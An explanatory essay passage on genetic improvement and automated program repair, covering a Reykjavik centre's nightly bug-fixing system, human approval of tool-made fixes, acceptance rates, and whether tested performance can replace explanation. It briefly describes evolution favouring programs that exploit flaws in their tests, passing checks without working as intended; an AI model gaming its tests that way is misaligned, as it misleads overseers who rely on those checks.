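Genetic improvement uses evolution to improve existing software, often by fixing bugs. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes such a system in everyday use at a rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik. The centre's software, Janus Manager, has over 25,000 lines of code and more than 40 users. During the day it logs any input that causes an error. At night it turns these inputs and variations of them into new tests, then evolves lists of edits to its own code. In the morning the developers receive a report recommending the shortest list of edits that passes every test.

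In six months this process fixed 22 bugs and roughly halved the cost of maintaining the software. The developers accepted 14 of the fixes as suggested, removed unnecessary edits from four and made small adjustments to the other four. No suggested fix had more than five edits, so the developers could easily read them all.

Developers had good reason to read the evolved fixes, because the new tests counted any output as correct if it did not cause an error. Haraldsson and colleagues warn that this could give developers false confidence. One of the bugs occurred when a user searched for a free meeting room without giving a time of day. The evolved fix caught the error and used 8 a.m. It would have passed those tests with any other time, but a developer could see that 8 a.m. was already the default in the original code.

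In 2020 every genetic improvement system in use required people to approve its changes, according to *Genetic Improvement @ ICSE 2020* (2020). One of these systems was Facebook's SapFix. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* states that engineers are always involved and decide whether to deploy a proposed fix.

There are more figures for machine-made changes in general. The table draws on *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (Williams, Callan and colleagues, 2024), *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila and Tait, 2025) and *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025).

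| Source of the changes | Share accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that removes old feature switches, Bloomberg | 5–8% | Williams and colleagues |
| Improvements based on edits to Stack Overflow answers | 21% (12 of 57, some still under review) | *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* |
| Language-model agent, Meta | 25.5% (31.5% of those reviewed) | Maddila and Tait |
| Getafix, Facebook | 42% | Williams and colleagues |
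| Fixie, Bloomberg | 48% | Williams and colleagues |
| B-Assist, Bloomberg | 75% | *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* |
| Coding agents | 84% | *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* |

Most of these changes did not come from evolution, and the rates are hard to compare because the tools did different jobs. The rates also depend on how the changes are presented. B-Assist, for example, shows its suggestions to the engineers who know the code best while they are already working on it. A high rate may reflect lenient reviewers as well as good changes.

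Reviewers may prefer code that looks familiar. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) reports that people accepted more fixes from PAR, a tool that follows developers' own repair patterns, than from GenProg, which uses genetic programming. This preference makes sense if familiar fixes are easier to check, but a familiar-looking fix can still be wrong.

### Is tested performance enough?

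Some people think nobody should rely on a program for an important decision unless someone can explain how it works. The mortgage example supports this view. A program could predict very accurately who will repay a loan and still discriminate, and tests of its accuracy would not reveal this. A rejected applicant may also be entitled to a reason. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat transparency as one of several requirements for software that takes over social functions, along with predictability, resistance to manipulation and having someone who is responsible for failures, but they do not require an explanation in every case.

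The opposing view is that people can rely on a program if it performs well in thorough tests. Nobody fully understands how lithium works, but doctors prescribe it for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it helps and they know which side effects to monitor. On this view, it would be odd to reject a program that makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives just because nobody can explain it. Inspection can fail too, since readers may trust a wrong comment or think they understand code when they don't. Even if they read the code correctly, they may not be able to tell how well it will perform.

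The comparison with medicines is fair up to a point. Testing software is much cheaper than testing a drug, and copies of a program are identical, unlike patients. But identical copies also have the same faults and may all fail at once. A program can also respond completely differently to two almost identical inputs, so success in a thousand cases may be weaker evidence about the next one than it would be for a drug.

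Selection favours any program that passes the tests used during evolution, including programs that exploit flaws in those tests, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a program works as intended. Overseers need fresh tests, such as the 402 problems that Miao and colleagues kept out of the evolutionary process.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a harder case, in which an engineer has no idea how an aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but gives an assurance that the design is very safe. They doubt that any other kind of guarantee would be possible for an AI that has to solve problems nobody foresaw, absurd as this one sounds. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves either, but they had good reason to expect that the moves would lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that people can rely on such an assurance only if it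 comes from a procedure that would never approve an unsafe system, rather than from hope.

By that standard, an evolved sorting program doesn't need an explanation, because people can state exactly what it should do, and a proof or a wrapper can guarantee the result. Nobody can specify fair lending that completely, and a bank cannot tell from a single decision whether the program has discriminated. So it seems reasonable to require the bank to use a program that its auditors can explain, even if an evolved program predicts repayments slightly better.
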